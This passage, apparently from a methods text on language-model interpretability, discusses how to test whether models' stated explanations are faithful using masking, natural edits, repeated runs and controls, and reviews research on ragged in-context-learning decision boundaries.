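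Average gains were lowest on these moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on a diabetes dataset, at 42.8%. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a reader would have predicted better without its explanations. The average over all the datasets is therefore a poor reason to trust explanations on an ethical question.

### Answers from stored knowledge

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper with no experiments of its own, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that perturbation is an unreliable way to test such explanations, mainly because a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, models have kept predicting a sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed one. They add that answers vary between runs, that even a missing comma can change them, and that unnatural text can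 cause odd behaviour, such as a refusal to answer.

The argument against using masking to test a model's stated reasons is strong. Suppose a model says it labelled a film review positive because of the word "delightful", and the label stays positive when the investigator hides that word. The explanation may be wrong, the other words may have been enough for a positive label, or the model may have recognised the film and known from training that critics liked it. The investigator can't tell which from the unchanged label.

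A changed answer after a small, natural edit is much stronger evidence. If the investigator replaces "delightful" with "dreary" and the label becomes negative, stored knowledge of the film can't explain the change, because that knowledge was the same both times. The same is true of the nurse question, where both versions read naturally.

Repeated runs deal with random variation in the answers. In the nurse example, two runs of the same question would give different answers 38% of the time, and one run of each version would do so 60% of the time, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the edit had an effect. With 100 runs of each version, the rise from 26% to 70% for the older candidate is about seven times its typical error. To allow for sensitivity to wording, the investigator can also make edits that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one name with another that suggests the same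 group. These edits serve the same purpose as the random patches in the X-ray experiment.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend allowing for variation between runs and for sensitivity to wording. They would prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people act, but they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They therefore need a test of faithfulness, and natural edits with repeated runs and controls are a reasonable candidate.

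They also doubt that models have any access to the process behind their answers. The small advantage of self-explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that they have some, but it is far too small to justify trusting an explanation without checking it.

### A ragged boundary

Sensitivity to small changes also makes it harder to sort a language model's cases. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped the boundaries directly in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave each model a prompt containing pairs of numbers with their classes, and asked it to classify a new pair by learning from those examples without further training, which is called *in-context learning*. They repeated the question for every point on a 50 × 50 grid, so each map took 2,500 queries.

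Even when a straight line separated the two classes and the prompt contained 128 examples, the maps had ragged edges and scattered patches of the wrong class. Conventional classifiers drew smooth boundaries on the same kind of task. Larger models tended to be more accurate, and adding examples also improved accuracy, but neither made the boundaries smoother. GPT-4o's map was fragmented too.

The model's decision boundary moved when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the same 32 examples, renamed the classes, or stored the weights with less precision. Training a model on 1,000 similar tasks made its boundary smoother, provided the training changed more than the final layer.

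Scattered patches are another reason distance and flip rate can disagree. Suppose a case has 120 neighbours on the grid and five of them have the other label, including one right beside it. By distance, it is a boundary case, but its flip rate of 4.2% makes it a penumbra case under the earlier thresholds. The investigator can query all 120 neighbours on a grid, but a paragraph of text has far too many possible edits to query them all.

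The maps may make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and classifying pairs of bare numbers is an unusual task for a language model. Zhao and colleagues also found irregular boundaries for text, but they had to reduce the texts to two dimensions to draw the boundaries, which can place very different texts side by side.

A language model's label for a case depends on the whole prompt, including the order of the examples, so a case can be central with one order and a boundary case with another. An investigator who calls a case central should either state the exact prompt or perturb the order of the examples and the names of the classes along with the case.
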